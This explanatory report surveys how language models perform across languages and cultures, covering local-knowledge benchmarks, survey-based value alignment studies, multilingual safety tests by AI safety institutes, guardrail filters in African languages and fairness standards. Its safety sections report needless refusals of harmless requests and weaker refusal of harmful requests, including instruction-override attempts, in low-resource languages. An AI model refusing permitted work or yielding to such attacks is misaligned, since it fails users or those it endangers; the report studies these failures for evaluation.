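| Model | All questions, original | All questions, English | Local knowledge, original | Local knowledge, English |
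|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.7% | 71.2% | 75.2% | 63.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.3% | 64.7% | 57.0% | 51.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 58.6% | 62.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7% | 47.0% | 29.5% | 35.4% |

One possible reason is that a strong model retrieves a fact more easily in the language it learned the fact in. A question in Twi about a Ghanaian festival may resemble the Twi text describing it more closely than an English question would.

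Translation is the other likely reason. Nobody checked all of GPT-5.5's English translations, and some questions cannot be translated meaningfully. About 28,000 of the questions concern language and linguistics, and one about which Yoruba spelling is correct may make no sense in English. Most earlier tests translated English questions into other languages, while this one did the reverse. If translation makes questions harder, it would favour English in the earlier tests and the original language here.

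GPT-5.5 scored 2.7 points lower on region-agnostic questions and 9.1 points lower on local ones when questions were translated into English. The larger drop on local questions could occur because models retrieve local facts best in the local language, or because names of dishes and instruments are harder to translate than physics. Whatever the cause, judging these models by English translations would underrate GPT-5.5 and overrate Llama 3.1 8B.

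For weaker models, the main difficulty is the language itself. Romanou and colleagues calculated how often each model missed region-specific questions in the original language that it answered correctly in English. They then subtracted the same rate for region-agnostic questions, which require no local knowledge. For Qwen 3 32B, the rates were 32.7 and 26.9 percent. The 5.8-point difference, which reflects trouble specific to regional facts, was the largest for any model. Larger open-weight models were more accurate on region-agnostic questions, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that size narrows the gap between English and the original language.

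Both versions matter in practice because people don't always ask about local subjects in a local language. Bush and colleagues had 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba talk to a chatbot, first about university life and then about local food and culture. The share of messages in Spanish or the local creole, Papiamentu, rose from 15 to 24 percent when the subject became cultural, but the students still used mostly English.

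### Facts that models miss in both languages

Romanou and colleagues call a question "knowledge-dark" if 23 models as a group do no better than guessing in either language. They counted such questions only among those about fixed regional facts, because a wrong answer about a speed limit, for example, might come from applying another country's rule. Overall, 13.6 percent of the fixed-fact questions were knowledge-dark, but the share was much higher for some countries: 34.2 percent of 5,708 questions from Ghana, 30.0 percent of 8,406 from Nigeria and 25.3 percent of 2,013 from Ethiopia. Qatar and Israel also had high shares, but from only 259 and 117 questions.

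In Ghana, nearly half of the dark questions had scores significantly below chance. Random guessing would not produce such low scores, so the models probably favored certain wrong answers, perhaps because of a shared misconception. A mistake in the exam's answer key would also produce low scores.

The researchers conclude that the models most plausibly lack these facts altogether. That may not hold for the best models, since most of the 23 are open-weight. If only four of them answered a question correctly, the group's accuracy would be about 17 percent, which is below chance. Translation is again a problem. The Ghanaian questions are in languages such as Twi, Ga and Dagbani, and if GPT-5.5 misread one, its English translation would also be wrong. Models could then fail both versions for reasons unrelated to their knowledge of Ghana. For Nigeria, though, *NaijaFacts* makes missing knowledge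 the more likely explanation, because the strongest models it tested understood the languages and still lacked the facts.

### Countries that share a language

A language is a particularly poor guide to place when many countries share it. An answer about voting rules that is correct in Mexico may be wrong in Argentina. The benchmark's Spanish questions come from 20 countries, but about 30 percent of them are from Spain, so a model could score well in Spanish overall and poorly on the questions from Bolivia.

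The benefit of asking in the original language also varies between places that share a language. On average, the models' accuracy was 3.6 points higher in Chinese than in English on questions from mainland China, but 1.2 points lower on questions from Hong Kong. One possible reason is that English sources cover Hong Kong unusually well. Accuracy in Arabic was 2.6 points lower than in English on Moroccan questions and 0.1 points higher on Egyptian ones. These differences are small. Each compares two versions of the same questions, but Romanou and colleagues warn against using their data to rank countries by how much models know about them, because each country's questions come from different exams.

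Model rankings can also change from place to place. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average in the original languages, but another model beat it in 36 of the 91, though the difference was statistically significant in only eight. In Oromo, a language of Ethiopia, the small Gemma 3 4B came first, but its score of 27 percent is barely better than guessing, so the ranking there means little.

### The argument that AI reflects Western, educated people

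A model may lack facts about a place, and its answers may also reflect a Western view of questions on which people disagree. Critics often describe such systems as WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan coined the term in 2010 to criticise psychology for studying mainly people from such societies and generalising to everyone.

Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025), in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way*, apply the criticism to every stage of AI development. Developers collect text from the web, which leaves out people with little or no internet access. Mihalcea and colleagues put this group at 37 percent of the world's population. Many developers then use online platforms to hire annotators, who label data or rate answers. A 2018 report found that 75 percent of annotators on Amazon's Mechanical Turk were in the United States.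 Researchers also judge the finished systems with tests that assume Western habits. The paper distinguishes "knowledge bias", which comes from the pretraining text, from "alignment bias", which comes from later training on people's preferences. More text from Romania might correct knowledge bias without changing alignment bias.

Invented cases illustrate the concern. In one, a Romanian boy asks for a role model and is offered the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. Only tests of actual models can show whether this happens.

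### Comparing models with survey respondents

Researchers usually test models for a Western outlook with surveys. The World Values Survey has asked people in nearly 100 countries about religion, family, politics and morality since 1981. Researchers ask a model the same questions and measure how far its answers are from the ones people gave.

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) used ten survey questions to place five GPT models on a map of the world's cultures. One axis runs from concern with survival to self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular values. All five models resembled English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt moved the newer models' answers closer to that country's for 71 to 81 percent of countries and territories. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and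 Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) extended these findings to models other than OpenAI's.

The educated and rich parts of the label need data on individuals. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten commercial models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. They scored each answer as follows and averaged over the questions:

*agreement = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| ÷ number of answer options*

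If a person chooses 3 and a model chooses 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, which has 11 options, their agreement is 0.64. Swedes agreed with the models most and Bulgarians least, a difference of 0.09. People with more education or higher incomes agreed with the models more. The difference between those who felt most and least comfortable on their household's income was about 0.04.

This supports the argument that models reflect the views of privileged people, even within Europe. It fits less well with the explanation that models absorb the views of whoever writes the web. People who spent the most time online agreed with the models more than average, but so did people who spent the least. By place of residence, agreement was highest among people living on farms or in the countryside.

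### Where the 44 and 72 percent figures come from

The figures that Bush and colleagues cite for the link between digital resources and values come from Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*. They took 94 questions from the World Values Survey and 21 pairs of a country and a language, such as Kenya and Swahili. GPT-4o received each question in that language, with an instruction to answer as a citizen of that country would. The researchers averaged three answers and counted an error if:

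*|model's answer − survey average| ÷ survey average ≥ 0.5*

The logarithm of a language's share of websites accounted for 44 percent of the variation between pairs in GPT-4o's error rates and 72 percent in GPT-4-turbo's. GPT-4o's error rate was more than five times higher in the languages with the fewest websites than in those with the most.

These percentages describe differences among 21 error rates, so they don't mean that 44 percent of a model's values come from its training data. GPT-4o was answering on someone else's behalf, so its errors mostly reflect how well it could predict local opinion and are weak evidence of its own outlook.

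The error rule is also stricter at the low end of a scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, a model's answer of 3 counts as an error if the survey average is 2, but an answer of 5 does not if the average is 8. Many moral questions in the survey ask whether something is justifiable, with 1 meaning "never", and averages in religiously conservative countries are often very low. Several of the low-resource languages in the sample come from such countries, so the rule may exaggerate their error rates. Ethics was one of three topics on which these languages had noticeably more errors.

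Kazemi and colleagues found an unusually high error rate for Mandarin but left it out. Mandarin has far more websites than the low-resource languages in the sample, so including it would probably have weakened the correlation. The researchers suggest that Hindi and Swahili were outliers among the low-resource languages because English is widespread in India and Kenya. If so, the model learned about Indian and Kenyan opinion from English text, and the number of Hindi websites understates how much it could learn about Indian opinion.

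The drop from 72 to 44 percent suggests that the link was already weakening in 2024, partly because of better service for small languages. GPT-4o also made more errors than its predecessor in some high-resource languages, especially American English, which would weaken the link too.

More text might not help in every country. The answers differed most from the survey in countries including Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Tajikistan, and three of those four score poorly on internet freedom. Kazemi and colleagues point out that where people cannot write freely, even a large amount of web text may misrepresent what they believe.

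### Models built outside the West

If Western text explains the Western outlook of models, those trained on other text should have a different one. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the map exercise with twelve models, including four Chinese models and AceGPT, which had further training on Arabic. Ten models answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten, including the Chinese models, were in the half that favours self-expression. AceGPT refused the question about pride in its nationality, so the researchers could not place it.

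Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that training data is not a sufficient explanation. Their evidence weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because they asked every question in English, the Chinese models also learn from a lot of English text, and a refusal doesn't reveal a model's values.

They also doubt that a model's exact position means much. Merely changing the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units, as far as the distance between some countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings. For every model and question, they calculated:

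*noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) ÷ variation between models*

The ratio was above 1 in 42 percent of cases, meaning that in those cases the noise exceeded the differences between models. That is a good reason not to rank models by how Western they are. It is a weaker objection to the claim that they all lean Western, because if every model gave the same Western answer, the differences between them would be small and the ratio would be high.

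### Knowing local opinion and expressing it

Newer models can predict what people in a country think better than their ordinary answers suggest. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models 101 survey questions for 13 language-country pairs. For each prompt, they measured how much closer the model's answer was to local opinion than its answer to the plain English question. Distances are on a scale from 0 to 1, and a negative change means that the prompt moved the model further from local opinion.

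| Model | Local language only | User's country stated | Model plays a local person | Model predicts a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking GPT-5.4 to predict local opinion reduced the distance between its answers and that opinion by about a fifth, but writing in the local language did not reduce it. An Egyptian who writes in Arabic therefore gets answers about as far from Egyptian opinion as someone who writes in English, even though the model could partly describe that opinion if asked.

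Some earlier research found a larger role for language. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), which simulated a survey in Egypt and the United States, found that both the language of the prompt and the languages in the pretraining data mattered. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that language can significantly steer models towards the opinions of particular countries. Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the models and measures used. Wedgwood and colleagues also found that changing the language changed the answers, but not consistently towards local opinion.

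There is also evidence of cultural differences inside models. *The Culture Within* (2026) measured how similarly three models represent different countries internally. Countries with similar survey answers tended to have similar representations, even when the comparison was between countries equally far apart on the map. Missing data therefore cannot be the whole problem for values. Developers also choose how a model responds when no one has specified whose view to take.

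### Whether a country is a culture

Almost all of these studies treat a country as a culture, which hides minorities and internal disagreements. Wightman and colleagues recount a long dispute about this among survey researchers. Fischer and Schwartz argued in 2011 that values vary much more within countries than between them, and Akaliyski and colleagues replied in 2021 that nations remain powerful cultural units. Researchers also dispute whether survey questions mean the same thing everywhere. Alemán and Woods (2016) warned that the World Values Survey's measures of values are not comparable outside advanced post-industrial democracies, which would undermine its use in the countries that matter most to the argument.

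The European data partly support both sides. For most models, a respondent's country explained 15 to 22 percent of the variation in agreement, at least as much as 15 personal characteristics together. When Wightman and colleagues adjusted the samples so that all countries had a similar mix of people, the differences between countries barely changed. But on 21 questions about basic personal values, country mattered much less for most models. Country seems to shape people's opinions about politics and institutions more than their personal values.

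*Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) tries to avoid assuming that respondents share a culture. It uses Cultural Consensus Theory, a method for judging whether respondents share one set of beliefs from the pattern of agreement among them. The researchers applied it to ten countries, which they classified as single-culture or multi-culture by ethnic diversity. But ethnicity is only another proxy for culture, and people of the same ethnicity can disagree about religion or politics.

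How much this objection matters depends on what an evaluator is testing. Voting ages, currencies and units of measurement follow national borders, so testing them by country is correct. For moral and religious views, evaluators need to at least break down a national average by group.

### Whether matching a survey makes an answer right

A survey records what people think, and a majority can be mistaken. Averaging the answers can also produce a view that nobody holds. If half a country strongly supports a policy and the other half strongly opposes it, the average answer is neutral.

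Agreement scores can favour models that avoid taking a position. Suppose people's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 10. By the formula that Wightman and colleagues use, a model that always answers 5 would average 0.75 agreement, and one that always answers 0 would average 0.55. The two models they single out for choosing the midpoint, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, also had the two highest overall scores, which may partly reflect caution rather than shared values.

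Surveys are a better guide when the question is about public opinion itself. A charity or journalist may need to know what most Jordanians think about an issue, and the answer can be checked against a survey. But the same survey cannot determine what a model should tell a Jordanian who asks for advice. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether closer alignment is always better.

### When cultural fit conflicts with accuracy or rights

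The European survey includes a question about whether natural processes or human activity cause climate change. A model that follows the scientific evidence will disagree with respondents who doubt that evidence, which will lower its agreement score. Improving the model's cultural fit on this question would make its answer less accurate.

Other questions concern rights, including whether gay and lesbian couples should be able to adopt children. Most of the models supported equal rights or declined to answer. Wightman and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why religious respondents, and Muslims in particular, agreed with the models less than the average respondent did. A developer could increase that agreement by making a model oppose equal rights, but this would harm gay and lesbian people in the same communities.

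Kazemi and colleagues raise the same problem and propose an international minimum standard of values, comparable to the Geneva Conventions, within which models could adapt to different cultures. The proposal leaves open who would write the standard. A more modest reply is that a model can describe a view accurately without endorsing it. It can explain what most people in a country believe about adoption, and why, without telling a gay user that those people are right.

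Adapting to a user's culture risks stereotyping. Miao and colleagues warn that it can misrepresent people who belong to two cultures and reinforce what users already believe. They chose to study units of measurement partly because these are relatively safe to adapt, for example by giving a French user temperatures in Celsius.

Most local knowledge is harmless, but exam questions are not always neutral. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions involve disputed events or religious and political positions, and that the answer key for these may reflect one authority's view. They therefore treat a correct answer as one that matches a stated regional context, not as a judgment about which side is right.

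## Whether safeguards work equally well in every language

A chatbot can also protect people better in one language than in another. Besides training a model to refuse harmful requests, many developers run a separate filter, called a guardrail or guardian model, that checks messages and flags dangerous ones. Both the training and the filters rely mostly on examples in English and a few other languages, so neither is certain to work in Hausa or Telugu.

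A safeguard can fail by letting harm through or by blocking something harmless:

*harmful-answer rate = risky requests that get an unsafe answer ÷ all risky requests*

*needless-refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests*

Evaluators need to measure the rates of both harmful answers and needless refusals, because a model that refused everything would never give a harmful answer. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report both faults in Farsi. When asked how to deal with a neighbour making unlicensed firearms, a model answering in English advised the user to avoid contact and tell the authorities, but in Farsi it suggested talking to the neighbour. On questions about intellectual property, one model gave needless refusals in Farsi but was less cautious in English.

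### Joint tests by government institutes

Those findings come from a network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI systems. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three joint exercises by the network: a pilot in November 2024, a multilingual test in February 2025 and a test of AI agents in July 2025. It found no later exercises. Full reports on the multilingual and agent tests appeared in January 2026.

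The multilingual test covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The institutes translated prompts from three existing datasets, which produced over 6,000 new prompts. A full set for one language had 699 prompts: 251 attempts to make a model override its instructions, 148 prompts about privacy, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Singapore's institute ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged the answers, and people fluent in each language then labelled the answers as acceptable (safe and relevant) or not.

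Human labelers judged an average of 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7 percent of the other's. Every language was within about 10 to 15 points of English. Protection was weakest against attempts to override instructions, where at least one model fell to about 50 percent in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. On privacy, English was about 8 points behind the best language for one model and 14 points behind for the other. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points on the same type of harm, so a Swahili speaker's safety depended at least as much on the choice of model as on the language.

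The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' first account of the test, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), stressed that human reviewers had found errors by the automated judge, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The full figures only partly fit that pattern. The judge and the human annotators disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9 percent of answers), followed by Telugu (15.0), Mandarin (10.6), Farsi (8.9), French (8.3) and Korean (6.7). In the other four languages, including Swahili, they disagreed on 5 percent or less. These rates are not fully comparable, because the Farsi and Cantonese sets left out the attempts to override instructions, which caused the most disagreement in the other non-English languages.

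A judge can also agree with human annotators on most answers yet miss many of the unacceptable ones. Vij and colleagues give a full breakdown for 800 of the Japanese answers. Human annotators found 111 of them unacceptable, and the judge caught only 52 of those. Because it flagged no acceptable answers, it still agreed with the annotators on 93 percent of the 800. An evaluator who relied on the judge alone would have put the rate of unacceptable answers at 6.5 percent instead of 13.9. The annotators could see the judge's verdicts, which may have raised the rate of agreement.

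The July 2025 exercise tested agents, models that use tools such as email to carry out a task. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The institutes dropped Cantonese and Malay and added Hindi. Some tasks asked for help with fraud, and others were harmless but risked leaking private information. A larger closed model passed 46 percent of the tasks on average, and a smaller open-weight model passed 23 percent. The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, at about 40 percent, but only the larger model did better in English.

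Those pass rates reflect more than safety, because an agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or being unable to operate a tool. Such failures affected about 30 percent of the harmless tasks even in English. The judging was also less reliable than in the earlier exercise. Depending on the language, one judging model disagreed with human annotators on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, and the judging models were usually too lenient. With these error rates, an automated test could easily miss a real difference between languages or show one that does not exist.

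### Filters in African languages

The institutes' tests included only one African language. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as filters in ten of them: Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. They based their benchmark on questions that 155 experts in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda wrote for a Google project. The experts included health workers, lawyers, teachers and religious leaders. One question was about a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the health risks.

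GPT-5 turned each question into a policy of five to eight rules for an AI assistant. Two other models then wrote one conversation in which the assistant followed the policy and another in which it broke a rule. A filter had to tell the two conversations apart. The table gives each filter's F1 score (precision and recall combined) for spotting violations.

| Model | Type | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Both in the African language |
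|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 | General | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | Filter that applies a given policy | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DynaGuard 8B | Filter that applies a given policy | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| PolyGuard 7B | Multilingual filter with fixed rules | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Filter with fixed rules | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |

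Fourteen of the 15 models did worse when everything was in an African language, which supports the conclusion that English tests overestimate safety in other languages. English scores were also an unreliable basis for choosing a filter. The 120B version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 13 points higher than DynaGuard in English but 23 points lower in the African languages.

The experts wrote only the starting questions, in a project separate from the benchmark. Models generated the policies and conversations in English, and Google Translate produced the African versions, so some of the lost accuracy may come from translation. Abdullahi and colleagues discarded pairs that scored badly on an automated check of translation quality, which left 98 of 388 test pairs in Igbo. Native speakers of only four languages reviewed the translations, 20 pairs each. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain,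 but translation errors probably do not explain all of it, since DeepSeek lost 15 points even with the original English policy.

### Refusals and answers that make no sense

Filters only classify text, but *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) also examined models' answers to users. For each of ten African languages, the researchers built about 500 local situations, each with two harmless and two harmful requests, so that the intention varied within the same setting. Grok 3 wrote the material in English, and native speakers checked the situations, labels and translations. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored ten models' answers on risk handling and language quality. The table shows five of the models.

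| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

As in the medical and translation tests, the best closed model had almost no gap and the small open-weight models had very large ones. GPT-5.6 Luna's lead deserves some caution because the judge was a model from the same family.

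Small models often failed to help with a harmful request only because their answer was garbled or off topic. Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance". An evaluator who counted every unhelpful answer as a refusal would conclude that a model was safe when it merely wrote bad Wolof. The same model would be useless for harmless questions, and might start giving harmful help once its Wolof improved.

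Older small models also answered many more harmful requests in languages with little text online. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three such models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in languages that each make up more than 1 percent of Common Crawl, but 43.9 percent in languages that each make up less than 0.1 percent. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), four small models refused between 83 and 100 percent of harmful prompts in English and between 5 and 60 percent in Somali.

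There is less evidence that models needlessly refuse requests more often in some languages than in others. Aziz and colleagues found that models refused only 9.8 percent of harmless requests in the low-resource languages. *TukaBench* (2026) reports a much higher rate, often close to 50 percent, but across English and six African languages together. The clearer difference between languages was that models more often gave off-target answers to harmless questions in African languages. Filters may cause more unequal blocking than the chatbots themselves. Azime and colleagues found that Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harm in African languages, while the other filters they tested tended to flag harmless messages.

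Some differences in refusal rates between languages are not caused by a shortage of training text. *PowerBench* (2026) cites a finding by Pan and Xu that models from Chinese developers refuse questions about Chinese politics more often in Chinese than in English. Chinese speakers who meet these refusals get less information even though their language is well represented in the training data. On PowerBench's own requests, which do not concern Chinese politics, models refused in Chinese about as often as in other languages.

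### The older problem of content moderation

Social media companies used automated systems to find hate speech and incitement in many languages before chatbots became common. The best-known failure came before Kenya's 2022 elections, when the campaign groups Global Witness and Foxglove investigated Facebook's checks on advertisements. Olofsson (2026), in *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded*, writes that Facebook approved Swahili ads calling for ethnic violence, and calls this the predictable result of moderation designed around English.

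The case is weaker evidence for a language gap than that account suggests. In an earlier article, *When AI Can't Understand Your Language, Democracy Breaks Down*, Olofsson (2025) notes that Facebook also approved hate speech in English and that the investigation did not identify the cause. If moderation failed in both languages, a lack of Swahili data cannot be the whole explanation. The system may have lacked knowledge of Kenyan politics, which would be a gap in cultural coverage, or Facebook may have checked Kenyan ads poorly.

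Evidence from Nigeria points more directly to language. Olofsson's 2025 article cites research showing that the usual scores for hate-speech detection systems greatly overstate how well they work on Nigerian political speech, which mixes languages and includes Pidgin. A system can do well on tests that use one language at a time but miss incitement in the mixture people post. Most of the chatbot safety tests described above share this weakness because they use one language per prompt. Vij and colleagues also note that their prompts were in formal Farsi, although native speakers might write to a chatbot informally.

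### Scarce text or missing safety training

A model that answers a harmful request in Khmer may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. More Khmer text in pretraining would address the first problem, while the second calls for better post-training. Aziz and colleagues looked for signs of detection in the models' internal activity. In low-resource languages, harmful and harmless requests produced distinguishable patterns, even in many cases where the model did not refuse. But the pattern for harmful requests was weaker than in high-resource languages, so it may have been too weak to trigger a refusal.

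Ivanova (2026) found in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* that one model barely distinguished harmful from harmless requests in Bashkir and Tajik, and linked this to how little of either language its training data probably contained. The two results are compatible, because a model needs some minimum knowledge of a language to recognise a dangerous request, and above that minimum it still has to learn to refuse.

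In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) held pretraining fixed and varied the safety training. They took two Llama models that no longer refused harmful requests reliably and retrained them on examples of good refusals, either in English alone or in 12 European languages. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that then got a harmful answer. The smaller languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

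| Safety examples | 70B model, six larger languages | 70B model, six smaller languages | 8B model, six larger languages | 8B model, six smaller languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 1.2% | 9.1% | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| All 12 languages | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 6.0% |

In the 70B model, training in all 12 languages nearly closed the gap. The rate in Slovenian fell from 19.8 to 1.5 percent without any additional Slovenian web text. The 12-language set had 12 times as many examples as the English one, which could account for some of the improvement. But training in only the six larger languages, with six times as many examples as the English set, still left a rate of 5.2 percent in the smaller languages, so the choice of languages probably mattered too. The 8B model, however, did better in the smaller languages after training in English alone. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English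 examples are not enough, but their evidence supports this only for the larger model.

Adapting a model to African languages and training it on examples of suitable answers and refusals both seem to improve safety in those languages. In the *AfriGuard* test, Qwen3.5 4B scored 36.0 for safety, while AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, a version adapted to African languages, scored 50.6. The adapted version scored lower in English, at 70.0 compared with 78.0 for the original. Azime and colleagues also trained another small model, Tiny Aya Earth, on examples of suitable answers and refusals. Its F1 score for telling safe from unsafe requests in African languages rose from 75.5 to 86.8 percent, and it properly refused many requests that had previously produced garbled answers.

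Premise 2 therefore holds for safeguards if "training data" includes the examples that developers use in post-training. If it means only web text, the premise explains the failures in Bashkir and Tajik better than those in Slovenian. A language's Common Crawl share can still predict weak safeguards, as it did for Aziz and colleagues, partly because developers tend to neglect the same languages in pre-training and post-training. But a shortage of web text does not explain a lack of refusal examples in Slovenian, because developers can generate such examples with models. Krasnodębska and colleagues used fewer than 3,000 training examples per language and generated nearly all of them this way.

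## When unequal performance is unfair

Developers' choice to leave Slovenian out of safety training may be unfair, but a gap in scores doesn't prove that it is. The Belgian philosopher Van Parijs writes in *Linguistic Justice* that an inequality between languages "is not necessarily a linguistic injustice".

Not all performance gaps are unfair. Indonesian probably scores lower in translation tests because it has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", and no developer is at fault for that. A gap is unfair only if it deprives people of something they have a claim to, such as reliable health advice, and someone could reduce it at a reasonable cost and has no good reason not to. The chest-pain answers in Pashto clearly involve something that matters, and the same chatbot could sometimes give the warning in English. It would be much harder to call a gap in how well a chatbot writes limericks unfair.

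The critic also needs a standard for how well the system should have worked in Pashto.

### Four standards and one case

Suppose a company's chatbot serves two languages. Language A has 90 million speakers and language B has 10 million. On a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (as good as possible), the chatbot scores 0.9 in A and 0.3 in B. The company can keep it or choose one of four plans, with these invented results:

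| Plan | Score in A | Score in B | Gap | Average per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current system | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Polish A | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Add training in B | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| Shift effort from A to B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Use a weaker model for both | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |

If fairness means equal scores in every language, the company should use the weaker model, even though 90 million people would then lose more than a quarter of the quality they have now.

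Under a standard of sufficiency, every language only has to reach a level that is good enough. If that level is 0.6, the current system and polishing A both fail. The other three plans pass, and the standard gives no reason to prefer one over another, so a remaining gap of 0.3 is no objection to adding training in B. If the level is 0.75, every plan fails. The right level presumably depends on the use, since people need more accuracy from advice about a medicine than from a film recommendation.

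Giving priority to the worst served means that an improvement counts for more when the people who get it start with worse service. Under the strictest version, only the lowest score matters, which supports shifting effort from A to B. A milder version might instead support adding training in B, because shifting effort to raise B from 0.6 to 0.7 would lower the score for each of A's 90 million speakers by 0.1.

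Further improving A produces the greatest total benefit. A gain of 0.08 for each of 90 million people adds up to 7.2 million, while a gain of 0.3 for each of 10 million adds up to 3 million.

Shorten and Morales-Gálvez (2026), in *Equality Amongst Speakers of English*, distinguish egalitarians, who want equality of condition, from sufficientarians and prioritarians. All three would object to the current system, for different reasons. Someone who cares only about total benefit would object to a gap only where money does more good in the language with worse service. That can happen, since a little extra text helps a small language far more than a large one, but it doesn't in this example. A defender of premise 3 therefore has to argue that something besides total benefit matters.

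All four standards assume that people want higher scores. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) questions this using the example of phones that predict the next word of a message. These predictions work less well for African American English than for standard American English. The philosopher John Rawls held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged, and a designer who followed this principle might give up some accuracy in standard English to gain some in African American English. Speakers of African American English might welcome that, since messaging apps often mark their words as misspelled. Or they might find it stereotyping and insulting to have a phone predict how they talk. Someone would have to ask them, because accuracy scores don't measure whether people want the predictions.

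### A measure of global utility

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, proposed a way to combine scores in many languages into one number. They first define the utility of a technology in each language:

*utility = performance in the language ÷ best possible performance*

They then give each language a weight that depends on its number of speakers, *n*, raised to a power τ (tau) between 0 and 1:

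*weight = n^τ ÷ sum of n^τ over all languages*

*global utility = sum of (weight × utility) over all languages*

For the current system in the example, the result depends heavily on the power:

| Power τ | Weight of A | Weight of B | Global utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.81 + 0.03 = 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.675 + 0.075 = 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |

At power 0.5, the weights are proportional to the square roots of the speaker numbers, so speaker numbers of 90 and 10 give weights in a ratio of 3 to 1.

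Choosing the power is a moral decision about who counts. At power 1, every person counts equally, so the measure is the average per speaker. At power 0, every language counts equally, so each speaker of B counts as much as nine speakers of A. The general rule is:

*weight of one speaker of B ÷ weight of one speaker of A = (speakers of A ÷ speakers of B)^(1 − τ)*

Spanish has 560 million speakers and Icelandic has 370,000. If each language were weighted by its number of speakers raised to the power 0.5, one Icelandic speaker would count as much as about 39 Spanish speakers. At power 0, which weights all languages equally, one Icelandic speaker would count as much as about 1,500. Such weightings are hard to defend if only individuals have moral claims, but they make more sense if a language has value as the carrier of a community's culture, which its speakers would lose together.

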